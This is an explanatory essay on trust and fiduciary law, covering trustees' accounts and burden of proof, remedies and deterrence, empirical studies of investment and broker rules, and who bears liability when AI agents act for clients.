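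Striking out a payment can lead to a very large claim. In *AIB Group v Mark Redler* (2014), a bank lent £3.3 million on a house on condition that its solicitors first paid off an earlier mortgage. The solicitors mistakenly left about £300,000 of that mortgage unpaid, and the house later sold for only £1.2 million. The bank argued that the solicitors should restore the whole loan, less what it had recovered. The UK Supreme Court awarded only the loss the mistake caused, roughly the unpaid £300,000, because the fall in house prices would have cost the bank the rest anyway. Penner (2016) criticises the judges for leaving unclear whether beneficiaries have lost the right to strike out payments in all cases or only in some. The niece's claim is safe on either view because the trust lost the whole fee.

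### Who has to prove each entry

The High Court of Justice's *Andrew Frank Pitman Hubbard & Anor v Robert William Pitman Hubbard* (2025) shows how much the burden of proof matters. Robert Hubbard and his former wife Ann were trustees of farmland, most of which they held for themselves and for Robert's brother Andrew and his wife Nikki, who had a 20% share between them. In 2022 a housebuilder bought much of the land for £5.5 million. The trustees' account showed about £9 million of income and £5.87 million of expenditure, and Andrew and Nikki made 63 objections. *Accounting to Ten* (Saunders, 2025), a barrister's summary of the case, reports that the judge disallowed 22 heads of expenditure, including some that the trustees had conceded.

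Robert and Ann had to prove their expenditure because trustees may spend trust money only as the trust allows. Trustees therefore have to show that each payment was proper, and the beneficiaries do not have to prove a breach. Trustees are also better placed to provide the evidence, because they are there when the money is spent and can ask for a receipt or keep one. If beneficiaries had to prove that payments were improper, a trustee could defeat most claims by keeping no records.

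The burden of proof is reversed for income, where the beneficiaries must prove that the trustee received more than the account shows. Robert's account included £86,002 of farm rent. The judge raised this to £107,500, the figure Robert had given in an earlier statement. Nikki had also obtained some invoices from the farmer who rented the land, which she could do only because she knew about him. A trustee who keeps income without recording it is therefore more likely to escape liability than one who invents an expense.

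### What courts infer from missing records

The judge in *Hubbard* described a "gold standard" of proof for an expense, in which the trustee explains the payment, produces an invoice or bank record, and testifies about why the trust needed it. Courts often accept less. According to Law Journals' case summary *Henchley & ors v Thompson & anr* (2024), a court need not see a document for every item. It can consider whether the expense is plausible, why the documents are missing, and how hard the trustee tried to replace them. Judges are more forgiving about old expenses if the trustee has made a real effort.

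Robert claimed £298,000 for renovating a trust-owned bungalow that he lived in, but the only source for this figure was one line in a spreadsheet. Everyone agreed that he had done some work, but he had no invoices, drawings, relevant bank entries or surveyor's estimate of the cost. His second wife, a bookkeeper, said she threw away business papers after six years. The couple also blamed a stolen laptop and, for the first time at the trial, a fire. The judge did not believe that a bookkeeper would destroy records in the middle of a project when investors and co-owners were still owed an account.

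The judge disallowed the whole £298,000. He also disallowed £154,300 for property consultants, although he accepted that they had played an important part in the development. Robert said he had £75,000 of their invoices on his phone but never produced them. Robert had claimed each expense in full or not at all, and the judge said he could not allow a smaller sum without evidence to base it on.

This probably left Robert worse off than he would have been with accurate records, since the judge had no doubt that he had spent significant sums on the project. But if courts awarded a plausible guess instead, trustees who lost their records would do about as well as those who kept them.

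Courts are harsher on professionals and on anyone who destroys records in bad faith. In the nineteenth-century case *Gray v Haig*, a legal agent sued for an account of his dealings with his principal and destroyed the books that recorded them. The court presumed against him "everything most unfavourable" consistent with the known facts. But an honest amateur may get a reasonable allowance despite poor records. Even the harshest presumption does little to help the principal if nobody knows a transaction took place.

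### Why the money must stay separate

A trustee who mixes trust money with their own commits a breach even if none of it goes missing. Suppose a trustee pays £30,000 of trust money into a personal account that already holds £20,000, then spends £25,000 on a car. No one can tell from the bank statement whose money paid for the car. English courts resolve that doubt against the trustee, so the beneficiary can generally claim the remaining £25,000 and demand another £5,000 from the trustee. But the trustee's creditors may have emptied the account before the beneficiary gets to court. If the trust had its own account, a payment from it to the car dealer would have been obvious.

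The Uniform Trust Code lets a trustee pool the money of several trusts to invest it, if the records clearly show each trust's share. Pooling can be cheaper than investing separately and, according to the official comment, is less risky than mixing trust money with the trustee's own.

In *Hubbard*, the judge could not separate the trust's costs from the personal costs of the trustee, Robert. Robert's business account was overdrawn by nearly £1.5 million at one point, and he could not show what he had borrowed the money for. The judge accepted that the trust had needed some working capital but disallowed £278,849 of interest and bank fees. He also disallowed £945,415 of one law firm's fees because the firm had worked on Robert's divorce and his disputes with investors as well as the land sale, and the evidence did not allow the judge to separate the fees for each.

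### Beneficiaries who cannot use an account

These procedures depend on someone receiving the account, understanding it and objecting. Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, points out that beneficiaries are often children, incapacitated, or inexperienced with money and law. That is often why the settlor chose a trust instead of giving them the property.

An unborn child cannot receive a trustee's report, so the law lets a representative receive it instead. *The Trustee's Duty to Inform Under the Colorado Probate Code* describes a rule that trustees must notify current beneficiaries and the representatives of people with future interests when they register a trust. Representation works only if the representative is competent and has the same interests as the person represented. A father representing his daughter may understand the account no better than she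 does, or he may have a conflict of interest because he has lived rent-free in a house held in the trust.

Other beneficiaries do not know they have any rights. The original Uniform Trust Code lets a settlor hide even the existence of a trust from beneficiaries under 25. The Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* (2025) goes further by making the general duty to inform subject to the terms of the trust. Settlors can have good reasons for secrecy, such as not wanting a teenager to grow up expecting a fortune, but secrecy also protects a dishonest trustee.

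The risk is particularly high if the settlor has kept the power to revoke the trust. While she has the mental capacity to revoke it, the trustee reports only to her. If she develops dementia, the beneficiaries normally become entitled to reports, but she may have directed the trustee not to tell them that the trust exists. Then there may be nobody who can both receive a report and understand it. Powers of attorney can have the same problem. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a legal agent generally has to disclose records only if a court orders it or the principal, a guardian or someone else with authority asks.

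Even a well-informed beneficiary may decide not to complain. Kelly notes that the trustee can often pay lawyers out of the trust, and may also decide how much the beneficiary receives next year. There are no reliable figures on how often trustees escape liability, so it is hard to know how large penalties must be to deter them.

### Who else can check

The official comment to the Uniform Trust Code describes continuing court supervision of trusts as the rare exception. The Kansas Judicial Council notes that section 813 changed Kansas law, which had required trustees to file accounts with a court unless someone entitled to waive the requirement did so. Filing creates a record that the trustee cannot later rewrite. But a judge who sees only the trustee's figures cannot know about a receipt the trustee left out, and has little reason to question a plausible expense if nobody objects.

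A co-trustee is better placed, with access to the bank statements and a say in decisions, but offers little protection if she relies on the other trustee. Ann Hubbard signed the main agreements and received monthly statements for a joint account, but she left Robert to manage the account and did not read the statements thoroughly. When Andrew and Nikki objected to the trustees' figures, she adopted Robert's answers while saying that she could not vouch for the facts.

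The Hubbard account may have looked more reliable than it was because accountants had prepared it. They used the trustees' records and explanations, and stated that they had not verified either. An audit that compared the figures with invoices and bank statements would probably have exposed the unsupported £298,000. Auditors are less likely to find rent that a tenant paid in cash and the trustee never recorded. A genuine invoice also does not prove that the work was for the trust.

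Charitable trusts may have no individual beneficiary who can sue, so American law relies mainly on state attorneys general. Kelly argues that attorneys general usually have too few resources and little political will to enforce trustees' duties. His main example is the Bishop Estate, a Hawaiian charitable trust with a multibillion-dollar fund for educating children. Each trustee took about $1 million a year while the investments returned 1%. One employee, who was also a state senator, used the estate's card to spend $28,000 at casinos and sex clubs. He had to repay the money, but the trustees later gave him a bonus that exactly covered the repayment and the tax on the bonus. An auditor who looked at the repayment and the bonus separately could easily have missed the connection.

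The trustees also had ties to the people who might have supervised them. Justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court chose the trustees, and a committee of public officials helped choose the justices. Many of those officials later became trustees. A newspaper exposé in 1997 led to investigations, and a court removed the trustees after the federal tax authority threatened the estate's charitable exemption. The attorney general had been preparing to sue them for nearly $200 million, but they settled using an insurance policy the estate had paid for, and returned no money themselves.

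## Remedies, deterrence and measured effects

When a fiduciary's accounts reveal a breach, a court decides what the fiduciary must pay or give up. That decision also affects whether other fiduciaries will risk a breach. Sitkoff considers this deterrence the core of fiduciary law.

### What a court can order

Compensation covers the principal's loss. A trustee who pays it restores the trust to the value it would have had without the breach, much as someone who breaks a contract pays the other party for the benefit they expected from it. Disgorgement, the remedy that enforces the no-profit rule, takes the fiduciary's gain instead.

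A court can also set a transaction aside. Take again the trustee who pays the full $400,000 for trust land, and suppose that it is equally likely to be worth $500,000 or $300,000 in three years. An ordinary buyer would break even on average. The trustee does worse, because the beneficiaries will undo the sale only if the land has risen. If *p* is the chance that they find out and succeed in court, his average result is

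½ × (1 − *p*) × $100,000 − ½ × $100,000 = −*p* × $50,000

He therefore loses on average if there is any chance of discovery. But a trustee who secretly knows that the land is already worth $500,000 gains $100,000 if he is not caught and only returns to where he started if he is. Setting the sale aside does little to deter that trustee.

Other orders protect the principal from future harm. American courts can forbid a breach that is reasonably likely, or remove a trustee who has committed a serious one. Kelly explains that removal was traditionally hard to get, particularly if the settlor had chosen the trustee. Modern law also allows removal when administration is ineffective, when circumstances have changed or when all the beneficiaries request it, as long as removal is in their interests and consistent with the settlor's main purposes.

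The threat of removal deters trustees more when they have more to lose. A company that charges 1% a year on a $2 million trust earns $20,000 a year. If it expects to stay for ten more years and discounts future income at 5%, those fees are worth about $154,000 today, before its costs. An uncle who manages the trust without pay would lose no fees and may welcome removal.

A fiduciary can also lose fees already earned. In *Imageview Management Ltd v Jack* (2009), an agent negotiated a goalkeeper's contract with a football club in return for 10% of his salary, and secretly took £3,000 from the club for arranging a work permit. The English Court of Appeal made the agent hand over the £3,000 and give up the commission. Losing the fee can be a strong deterrent when the secret payment is small by comparison. Suppose an agent expects a fee of £30,000 and could secretly take £3,000. Having to hand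 over only the £3,000 would never leave the agent worse off than refusing it, but losing the fee as well makes taking it a loss on average once the chance of having to pay exceeds one in eleven.

Punitive damages make the fiduciary pay more than either the loss or the gain. The old courts of equity did not award them. Until the mid-1970s there was hardly any American authority for awarding them against trustees, but courts in Missouri and California allowed them later that decade, and many other states have followed. Delaware and Maryland are among the states that do not allow them. Courts that award them usually require an "egregious" breach, such as one involving fraud, malice or recklessness. In England, Andrew Burrows, later one of the justices in *Rukhadze*, argued in 2005 that punitive damages should be available for breaches of equitable duties.

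### Choosing between loss and gain

Suppose a fiduciary can gain 100 from a breach that costs the principal 60, and is certain to be caught. If the only remedy is compensation, the fiduciary pays 60 and keeps 40, so there is still a financial reason to commit the breach. Under disgorgement, the fiduciary gives up the whole 100 and gains nothing from it.

Economists often defend the first result in contract law as an "efficient breach". If a supplier earns an extra 100 by breaking a contract and fully compensates the customer for a loss of 60, the supplier is 40 better off and nobody is worse off. Kelly argues that trusts are different because the settlor chose the beneficiaries to receive whatever the property yields. If the trustee finds a more profitable use for the property, the extra 40 belongs to the beneficiaries.

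Disgorgement also need not prevent the profitable deal, because the fiduciary can disclose it and offer the principal any price between 60 and 100. At a price of 80, each of them is 20 better off. Disgorgement therefore strengthens the incentive for disclosure that Sitkoff sees in the no-conflict rule. But the deal will not happen if obtaining consent costs more than the 40 they would share, which is quite possible if the beneficiaries are children and a court has to approve the deal.

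Easterbrook and Fischel had more trouble with disgorgement, because they regard fiduciary duties as contract terms and contract law usually measures damages by loss. Taking all of a fiduciary's profit looked "distinctly anticontractual" to them, but they eventually justified it as a way to make the parties negotiate. In their view, it works best when nobody can tell the right arrangement in advance, judges are bad at valuing things, and it is easy to negotiate once an opportunity appears. They did not think this set fiduciaries apart from other people who find it hard to write a complete contract.

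Their explanation suits a homeowner and an estate agent, who can easily negotiate, better than a trust for small children, where there may be nobody to negotiate with. Kelly's argument that the gain belongs to the beneficiaries still applies to such a trust, so it seems the better explanation for trusts.

Disgorgement can also be too small. If a trustee gains 80 from a breach that costs the beneficiary 100, handing over the gain leaves the beneficiary 20 short. Kelly therefore supports letting the claimant choose between disgorgement and compensation for the loss. A claimant who knows both figures will pick the larger, so a trustee who is certain to be caught can never profit from a breach or leave the beneficiary with a loss. American trust law already allows this choice. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's summary of that law, makes a trustee liable for either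 the amount needed to restore the trust or the trustee's personal benefit from the breach.

Kelly assumes that the beneficiary will know which figure is larger. Beneficiaries can usually estimate their own loss once they know the facts, but the trustee's profit may be in private bank accounts. The choice is of little use unless a court can make the trustee disclose those accounts.

### Breaches that go undetected

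The analysis so far has assumed that the fiduciary is always caught. But the *Restatement* says beneficiaries' efforts to detect wrongdoing are likely to be "inefficient if not ineffective". Kelly also thinks that trustees often escape detection, although he admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

If a fiduciary who gains 100 has to hand it over in only one case out of four, the average payment is 25 and the average profit from a breach is 75. Disgorgement that is perfect in each case that reaches court is then far too weak overall. To remove the expected profit, a court would have to multiply the gain *G* by some number *m* so that the average payment equals the gain:

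*p* × *m* × *G* = *G*, so *m* = 1/*p*

With *p* at one-quarter, the multiplier is 4, so the fiduciary pays 400 when caught. Of this, 100 is ordinary disgorgement. Kelly calls the other 300 "punitive disgorgement" and notes that courts and scholars have given it little attention.

The same reasoning applies to compensation, where the aim is to make the average payment equal the harm. The following figures return to the breach with a gain of 100 and a harm of 60:

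| Remedy | Payment if caught | Fiduciary's average profit if caught one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 60 | 85 |
| Disgorgement | 100 | 75 |
| Compensation × 4 | 240 | 40 |
| Disgorgement × 4 | 400 | 0 |

Multiplied compensation still leaves the fiduciary 40 ahead, as ordinary compensation did when detection was certain. The multiplier corrects for fiduciaries who escape detection, but not for basing the award on the claimant's loss when the fiduciary's gain is larger. Kelly therefore wants the claimant to be able to choose between loss and gain even when a court adds a multiplier.

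Kelly also uses the calculation to criticise American courts for reserving punitive damages for egregious breaches. A trustee who openly takes a valuable painting from the trust's walls has behaved outrageously, but he is almost certain to be caught, so there is little need for a multiplier. One who adds $50 to the trust's expenses every month has done something less shocking but may never be caught, so he should face the larger multiple if the aim is deterrence. Courts might still want to punish the first trustee because he deserves it, but that reason is separate from deterrence.

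#### Making it easier to win

The law-and-economics scholars Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman noticed the same problem in 1991. They compared a disloyal fiduciary with a thief, who will not stop stealing if the only consequence of being caught is having to return the goods. As Kelly describes their explanation of fiduciary law, courts respond mainly by making disloyalty easier to prove. The strict rule against self-dealing, for example, requires a beneficiary to prove only that the sale happened.

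The strict rule raises *p*, which reduces the need for a multiplier. But *p* combines the chance *d* that the principal discovers the transaction and the chance *w* of winning after discovering it:

*p* = *d* × *w*

If *d* is 40% and *w* is 50%, then *p* is 20% and the multiplier must be 5. A rule that makes victory certain raises *p* to 40% and reduces the multiplier to 2.5. The rule cannot reduce the multiplier further because it does not change *d*. Cooter and Freedman's argument is therefore a good defence of strict liability for conflicts of interest, but a weaker defence of limiting the remedy to simple disgorgement. They accepted that enforcement would remain imperfect, but thought that disgorgement often includes a disguised element of punishment that partly compensates for this.

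Easterbrook and Fischel had reservations about a rule that takes every profit, arguing that it gives fiduciaries no reason to find and pursue opportunities. This concern is real for honest fiduciaries such as the defendants in *Boardman*. But an agreed fee, a share of profits or a judge's allowance can reward fiduciaries without letting them decide in secret how much to take.

#### What a multiplier cannot fix

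A multiplier is hard to set because nobody knows *p*, the chance that a breach is detected. If a fiduciary gains 100 from a breach, a court that assumes a chance of one in four will order the fiduciary to pay 400. If the true chance is one in ten, the average payment is 40 and the breach still has an expected profit of 60. If the true chance is one in two, the average payment is 200, twice the gain. The chance also varies greatly between kinds of breach. A land sale may appear in a public register, whereas a cash payment from a tenant may leave no trace, so a single multiplier would be wrong for most breaches.

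Fiduciaries' limited wealth also weakens deterrence. Someone who has only 150, including the profit from the breach, cannot pay 400. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the average payment is at most 37.5, however large the order. If *W* is the most the fiduciary could be made to pay, no fine or damages award can remove the expected profit unless *p* is at least *G*/*W*, which here is two-thirds. Cooter and Freedman pointed out that increasing a sanction beyond the fiduciary's wealth has no further effect. Kelly replies that the same is true of punitive damages for accidents, and that ordinary disgorgement need not make the problem worse because a fiduciary often still has the asset. Both points are fair, but neither solves the problem when the fiduciary has already spent the money.

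Samuel Bray, another American law professor, considers the case for punitive damages against trustees unproven. He expects them to affect mostly cautious trustees, who already take their duties seriously, and to fail to deter the reckless ones who most need it. The arithmetic partly supports him, because a cautious person would rather pay 100 for certain than face a one-in-four chance of paying 400. A multiplier that is just high enough to deter someone indifferent to risk is therefore too high for someone cautious.

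Kelly is less worried that large awards would tempt beneficiaries to become victims on purpose, because a beneficiary normally does not choose the trust or the trustee and so has little opportunity. But Kelly accepts that someone who has already found a possible breach could use the threat of a multiplied award to extract a larger settlement. The risk would be greatest where the facts are unclear, because an innocent trustee facing a claim for four times the profit might pay to settle it.

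Given these difficulties, raising the chance of detection seems a better first step than raising the penalty. If a bank or auditor checked payments and *p* rose from one-quarter to three-quarters, ordinary disgorgement would leave an expected profit of 25 instead of 75. A modest multiplier could then deter the fiduciary who has only 150. Small trusts may be unable to afford the checks, but a court would not have to guess how many other breaches went undetected.

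Reputation might also deter fiduciaries without a court order. Kelly, following Leslie, doubts that reputation is enough in trust law. Trusts have no share price that falls when a trustee behaves badly, and an unhappy beneficiary generally does not know who the trustee's other clients are. Reputation is likely to matter more to a large trust company than to a relative who will only manage one trust.

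### Careless losses

Disgorgement does little to discourage carelessness, because a careless fiduciary often gains nothing except some saved effort. Suppose a trustee is selling a building and could spend time worth $12,000 to her on checking its value. The check would reduce the chance that she sells it for $200,000 too little from 20% to 5%. That would save the trust $30,000 on average, so the check is worth making.

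If a court took only the trustee's gain from skipping the price check, she would owe the $12,000 she saved. Any chance of escaping liability would then make her better off skipping it. Compensation gives her a much stronger reason to be careful. Her expected liability if she skips the check is $40,000 (20% of $200,000), but she owes nothing if she does it, even if the price turns out to be too low.

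Cooter and Freedman analyse the duty of care using the Hand formula, a negligence test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under it, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Cooter and Freedman see no need for disgorgement to deter breaches of this duty. American trust law formally offers a choice between remedies measured by loss and by gain for these breaches too, but Kelly finds that cases using disgorgement for carelessness are rare.

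Compensation, like disgorgement, deters less if trustees often escape liability. If the trustee has a one-in-four chance of being held liable, her expected liability falls to $10,000, which is less than the $12,000 cost of checking, so she no longer has a financial reason to check. Easterbrook and Fischel thought that courts find carelessness harder to detect than misappropriation. Kelly concludes that courts may need punitive damages more often for carelessness than for disloyalty.

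That conclusion is hard to accept as a general rule. Kelly himself notes that punitive damages could make trustees take excessive care, whereas disgorgement generally would not. Judges also make mistakes about whether carelessness or bad luck caused a loss. If a multiplier of 4 turned one mistaken finding about a $200,000 loss into an $800,000 bill, a sensible trustee might hold too many government bonds and commission unnecessary reports. A trustee can usually avoid liability for disloyalty by refusing the deal or asking for consent, but has no equally simple way to avoid making investment decisions. Kelly answers that a trustee who finds the risk too great can resign, but accepts that penalties would be excessive if they drove many trustees out or discouraged people from taking the job.

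For most careless losses, compensation combined with removal is probably the safer remedy, because it pays for the harm and puts someone more competent in charge.

### Trustees' response to a new investment rule

Calculations of deterrence assume that fiduciaries change their behavior when the law changes. The best-known test of this in trust law uses the prudent investor rule, which American states adopted at different times. If trustees respond to legal duties, those in states that had adopted the rule should have bought more shares than those in states that still had the older, more cautious law.

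Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2005), in *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, examined data on states and individual trust institutions from 1986 to 1997. After a state adopted the prudent investor rule, its trust institutions held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their assets in shares and correspondingly less in investments regarded as safe. Their *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation* (2010) puts this at a 3 to 10% increase in shareholdings, and attributes 10 to 30% of the overall rise in shareholdings over the period to the rule. By those figures, shares started at a little under half of the portfolios and rose by about 15 percentage points in all. The law therefore had a noticeable effect, but most of the move into shares would have happened without it.

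The result is surprising because the old rules were only defaults that a settlor could change. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suggest that the default mattered because trustees did not always act as the settlor would have wished, and because trustees could not rely on courts to enforce a clause that relaxed the rules. A bank might sensibly have kept to bonds even when the deed allowed other investments.

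Comparing states that changed the law at different times helps to rule out nationwide causes, such as the rising stock market of the 1990s. But a state's banks may have been moving into shares already and may have pressed the legislature to change the law, in which case the law would partly be a result of their behaviour. The data cover institutions, which have lawyers to tell them about new statutes, so an aunt who looks after a nephew's trust may respond differently. The reform also made it legally safer to do something many trustees probably wanted to do, and trustees may respond less readily to a rule that requires them to give up a profit.

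Holding more shares also doesn't prove that trustees became more prudent, since they might simply have taken more risk in a rising market. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (2017) examined this using reports of bank trust holdings and trusts' income tax returns. Shareholdings again rose after the reform. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's *Risk Management and the Prudent Investor Rule* (2020), a summary for practitioners, adds that they did not rise at banks whose trust accounts were small on average. That fits a rule that requires trustees to match risk to the particular trust, since the beneficiary of a small trust is often less able to afford a loss.

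However, the trusts' value did not become more sensitive to the stock market. A 1% change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was associated with a 0.5% change in the trusts' value both before and after the reform, according to an earlier summary of the research, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (2015). The proposed explanation is that trustees rebalanced more often, selling shares after they rose and buying them after they fell. The data include each trust's value only at the end of the year, so rebalancing during the year could hide some of the effect of holding more shares.

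An example shows that this is possible. Suppose shares rise by 20% in the first half of a year and 10% in the second, while bonds stay flat. A trust that starts with 60% in shares and doesn't rebalance gains 19.2%, and so does one that starts with 61.5% in shares and returns to that proportion at mid-year. But if shares rise by 20% and then fall by 10%, rebalancing increases the trust's gain instead of reducing it. The explanation therefore depends on how markets moved within each year. More frequent rebalancing does suggest that trustees were managing their investments more actively, as the new rule required.

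### Brokers' response to a duty of loyalty

Studies of financial advice are more relevant to the duty of loyalty, because advisers often earn more by recommending worse products. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, which are insurance contracts for retirement saving whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. Egan and colleagues found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

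The US Labor Department proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. Kelly cites an estimate that the change could save Americans $17 billion a year, or nearly 0.6% of about $3 trillion in retirement savings. Egan and colleagues found that after the proposal, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% and sales became more sensitive to expenses.

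InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* dates the proposed rule to April 2015 and the final rule to April 2016, and compares sales in the first quarters of those two years. Sales therefore fell before the Department had settled the final text. The prospect of the duty apparently deterred brokers and insurers from selling as many of these annuities.

Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19% over the same period, from $32 billion to $26 billion. This comparison helps separate the proposal's effect from a general fall in demand, which would have reduced sales of cheap and expensive products alike. If expensive annuities had made up half the market at the start, or $16 billion, their sales would have fallen by about $8.3 billion. Cheaper ones would then have replaced $2.3 billion of those sales, and the other $6 billion would have left the market.

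Sales figures cannot show whether that $6 billion went into better investments. Some customers may have bought a low-cost mutual fund, while others may have bought a different high-commission product or received no advice. The proposal was also national, so there were no unaffected states to compare against. Anything else that made expensive annuities less attractive in 2015 could account for part of the fall in sales.

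The rule did not last long enough to show how brokers would have behaved in the long run. The Trump administration began to undermine it before it was implemented in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. The Labor Department issued a replacement in April 2024, but two federal judges in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect. This left in place a 1975 regulation under which someone who gives one-time rather than regular advice is generally not a fiduciary under ERISA. Since June 2020, a separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule, Regulation Best Interest, has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when recommending securities, including variable annuities, but it does not make brokers fiduciaries.

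State law offers a longer-lasting comparison, because courts in only some states impose fiduciary duties on brokers. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this variation to study advisers who sell annuities. They concluded that the duty improves advice, and tried to find out how.

A fiduciary duty may raise a firm's fixed costs. If compliance costs $20,000 a year, a firm with 200 annual sales pays $100 per sale while a firm with 20 pays $1,000, so small firms may leave the market. Customers then get better advice only if the firms that leave gave worse advice than those that stay. The duty may also make bad advice more expensive for firms, for example because each unsuitable sale might lead to a lawsuit. Firms that stay in business then have a reason to recommend better products. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects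 matter.

The distinction matters for policy because, if the duty worked only through fixed costs, making it stricter could eventually drive out good firms along with bad ones. In the simulations, however, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. This is evidence against the common objection that a strict duty does more harm than good, at least for the quality of advice. The evidence is weaker for laws much stricter than any state has tried, because the simulations then depend on the model instead of on observed behaviour. Better advice may also come with fewer advisers or higher fees, so customers who can no longer find an adviser could be worse off even if everyone else gains.

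## Who owes the duties when software acts

Fiduciary duties influence trustees and brokers because courts can make them pay and clients can leave. An AI agent has no money or clients to lose, so if it puts a customer's savings into the wrong fund, the customer needs a person or company to hold responsible. Which person or company that is depends on who was using the software and on whose behalf.

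### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent or a trustee

Legal agency is a relationship between two persons, the principal and the legal agent. Both agree that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Companies and governments, as well as humans, count as persons in this sense because they can hold rights and owe duties.

The American Law Institute took the view in the Restatement (Third) of Agency that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and classed it as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. A program cannot be a legal agent even if it trades better than any broker, although a child can be one, even for a contract that would not bind the child personally.

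Adrian McCullagh, of the University of Queensland, reached the same conclusion in October 2026 after comparing British, Australian and American law. His abstract, which appears in Solum's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), calls "AI agent" a technological label and not an accurate legal one. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot consent to a role, take on fiduciary obligations or hold property. It therefore cannot be a trustee, because a trustee has to own the trust's assets. A settlor who wanted an AI agent to run a family trust would still need a human or corporate trustee, who would owe all the usual duties.

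The Restatement describes programs as instruments "at present", which leaves some room for change. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, argues that its drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that courts should recognise the personhood of systems that can handle unexpected events. If courts don't, he would accept an indirect route proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which people set up a limited liability company, put the software in control of it and leave it without any human members. The company could then own assets and make contracts. State legislatures could close this route by amending their company statutes, and Undark (2026) reports that states are writing legislation to prohibit AI personhood. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also calls personhood the wrong solution and discusses how to allocate responsibility among humans instead.

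Legal personhood alone would not make the duties enforceable, because an AI agent has no assets to pay a penalty. Setting up a company with $10,000 to hold the software would help little. If the company made $100,000 from a breach and passed the money on before anyone complained, a court could take only $10,000 from it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that software also has no reputation or freedom to lose. Liability can make the software behave better only by giving people a reason to change it.

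### The user as someone acting through a tool

If an AI agent is a tool, the law treats what it does as its user's own act. Outsiders then know whom they are dealing with, but the rule can be hard on the user. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy one £300 plane ticket and it buys ten. If a human agent had done this without actual or apparent authority, the nine extra purchases would not bind the user. On DeMott's account, a program's malfunction has the same consequences as any other machine's, even if neither the user nor the designer expected it. The user might escape the contract for another reason, such as a mistake the airline should have noticed, but could not argue that the software exceeded its authority.

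American legislation is consistent with this view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, uses the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes the program as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it.

Treating software as a tool does not make anyone owe its user a duty of loyalty. This matters more for an AI agent than for a typewriter. A typewriter's maker had no influence over what the owner typed, but the company behind an AI agent can influence which product the agent buys and may earn more from one choice than from another.

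The user may also be unprotected if a hacker takes over the AI agent and sends the user's money elsewhere. McCullagh finds that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. He therefore sees a case for strict liability, which would not require proof of fault, or for compulsory insurance.

### Professionals who use AI

A client is better off if the person using the tool is already a fiduciary. American investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and the law firm Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* explains that AI has not changed those duties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Act, and the director of its investment management division has told advisers not to wait for special guidance on AI,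 according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

The SEC has said most about voting, because advisers with large portfolios may have to vote on thousands of shareholder proposals. In January 2026 Brian Daly, the division's director, said AI offered "a compelling opportunity" to help with this work. But he said models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports.

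Advisers have already outsourced their judgement to proxy advisory firms, which recommend how to vote and often handle the whole process. Daly (2026) criticised this reliance in the same speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, and admitted that the SEC may have encouraged advisers to see the firms' services as a safe harbour from regulators. An adviser who let an AI agent vote because its vendor had a good reputation would be making much the same mistake.

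Daly was not speaking for the Commission, but its own guidance later in 2026 also leaves responsibility with the adviser. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, an adviser who accepts authority to vote should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The adviser can agree to a narrower role with the client's informed consent. The guidance also cites *Mosser v. Darrow* (1951), in which the US Supreme Court held a bankruptcy trustee liable for breaches he knew his agents had committed. By the same reasoning, an adviser who knows a program favours its vendor's funds should not be able to blame the program.

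SEC examiners now check whether firms describe their AI accurately and have adequate policies for supervising it, according to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*. The law firm Proskauer expects the SEC to focus on the duty of care rather than on conflicts of interest, the focus of an earlier proposed rule. Examiners would ask whether the adviser understood, tested and supervised the tool, and how the adviser kept decisions in clients' best interests, instead of searching the tool's inputs for signs of the adviser's own interests.

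Testing a program could miss a subtle conflict of interest. Suppose the program recommends sound funds that cost 0.2 percentage points a year more than equivalent ones and pay the adviser a commission. A client with a $500,000 account loses $1,000 a year, even though the program works reliably and its forecasts are accurate. A test would reveal the conflict only if someone compared the recommended funds with cheaper alternatives. The duty of loyalty applies whether or not examiners look for such conflicts.

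The American rule that protects trustees who delegate investment carefully also makes the manager owe the trust a duty of care. Software cannot owe a duty, so a trustee who hires a firm that invests with AI can rely on the rule, but one who runs an AI agent herself probably cannot. That trustee would not be liable for every loss, because a court would still judge her process, but she would have to show that she was prudent in choosing the software, setting its limits and checking its trades.

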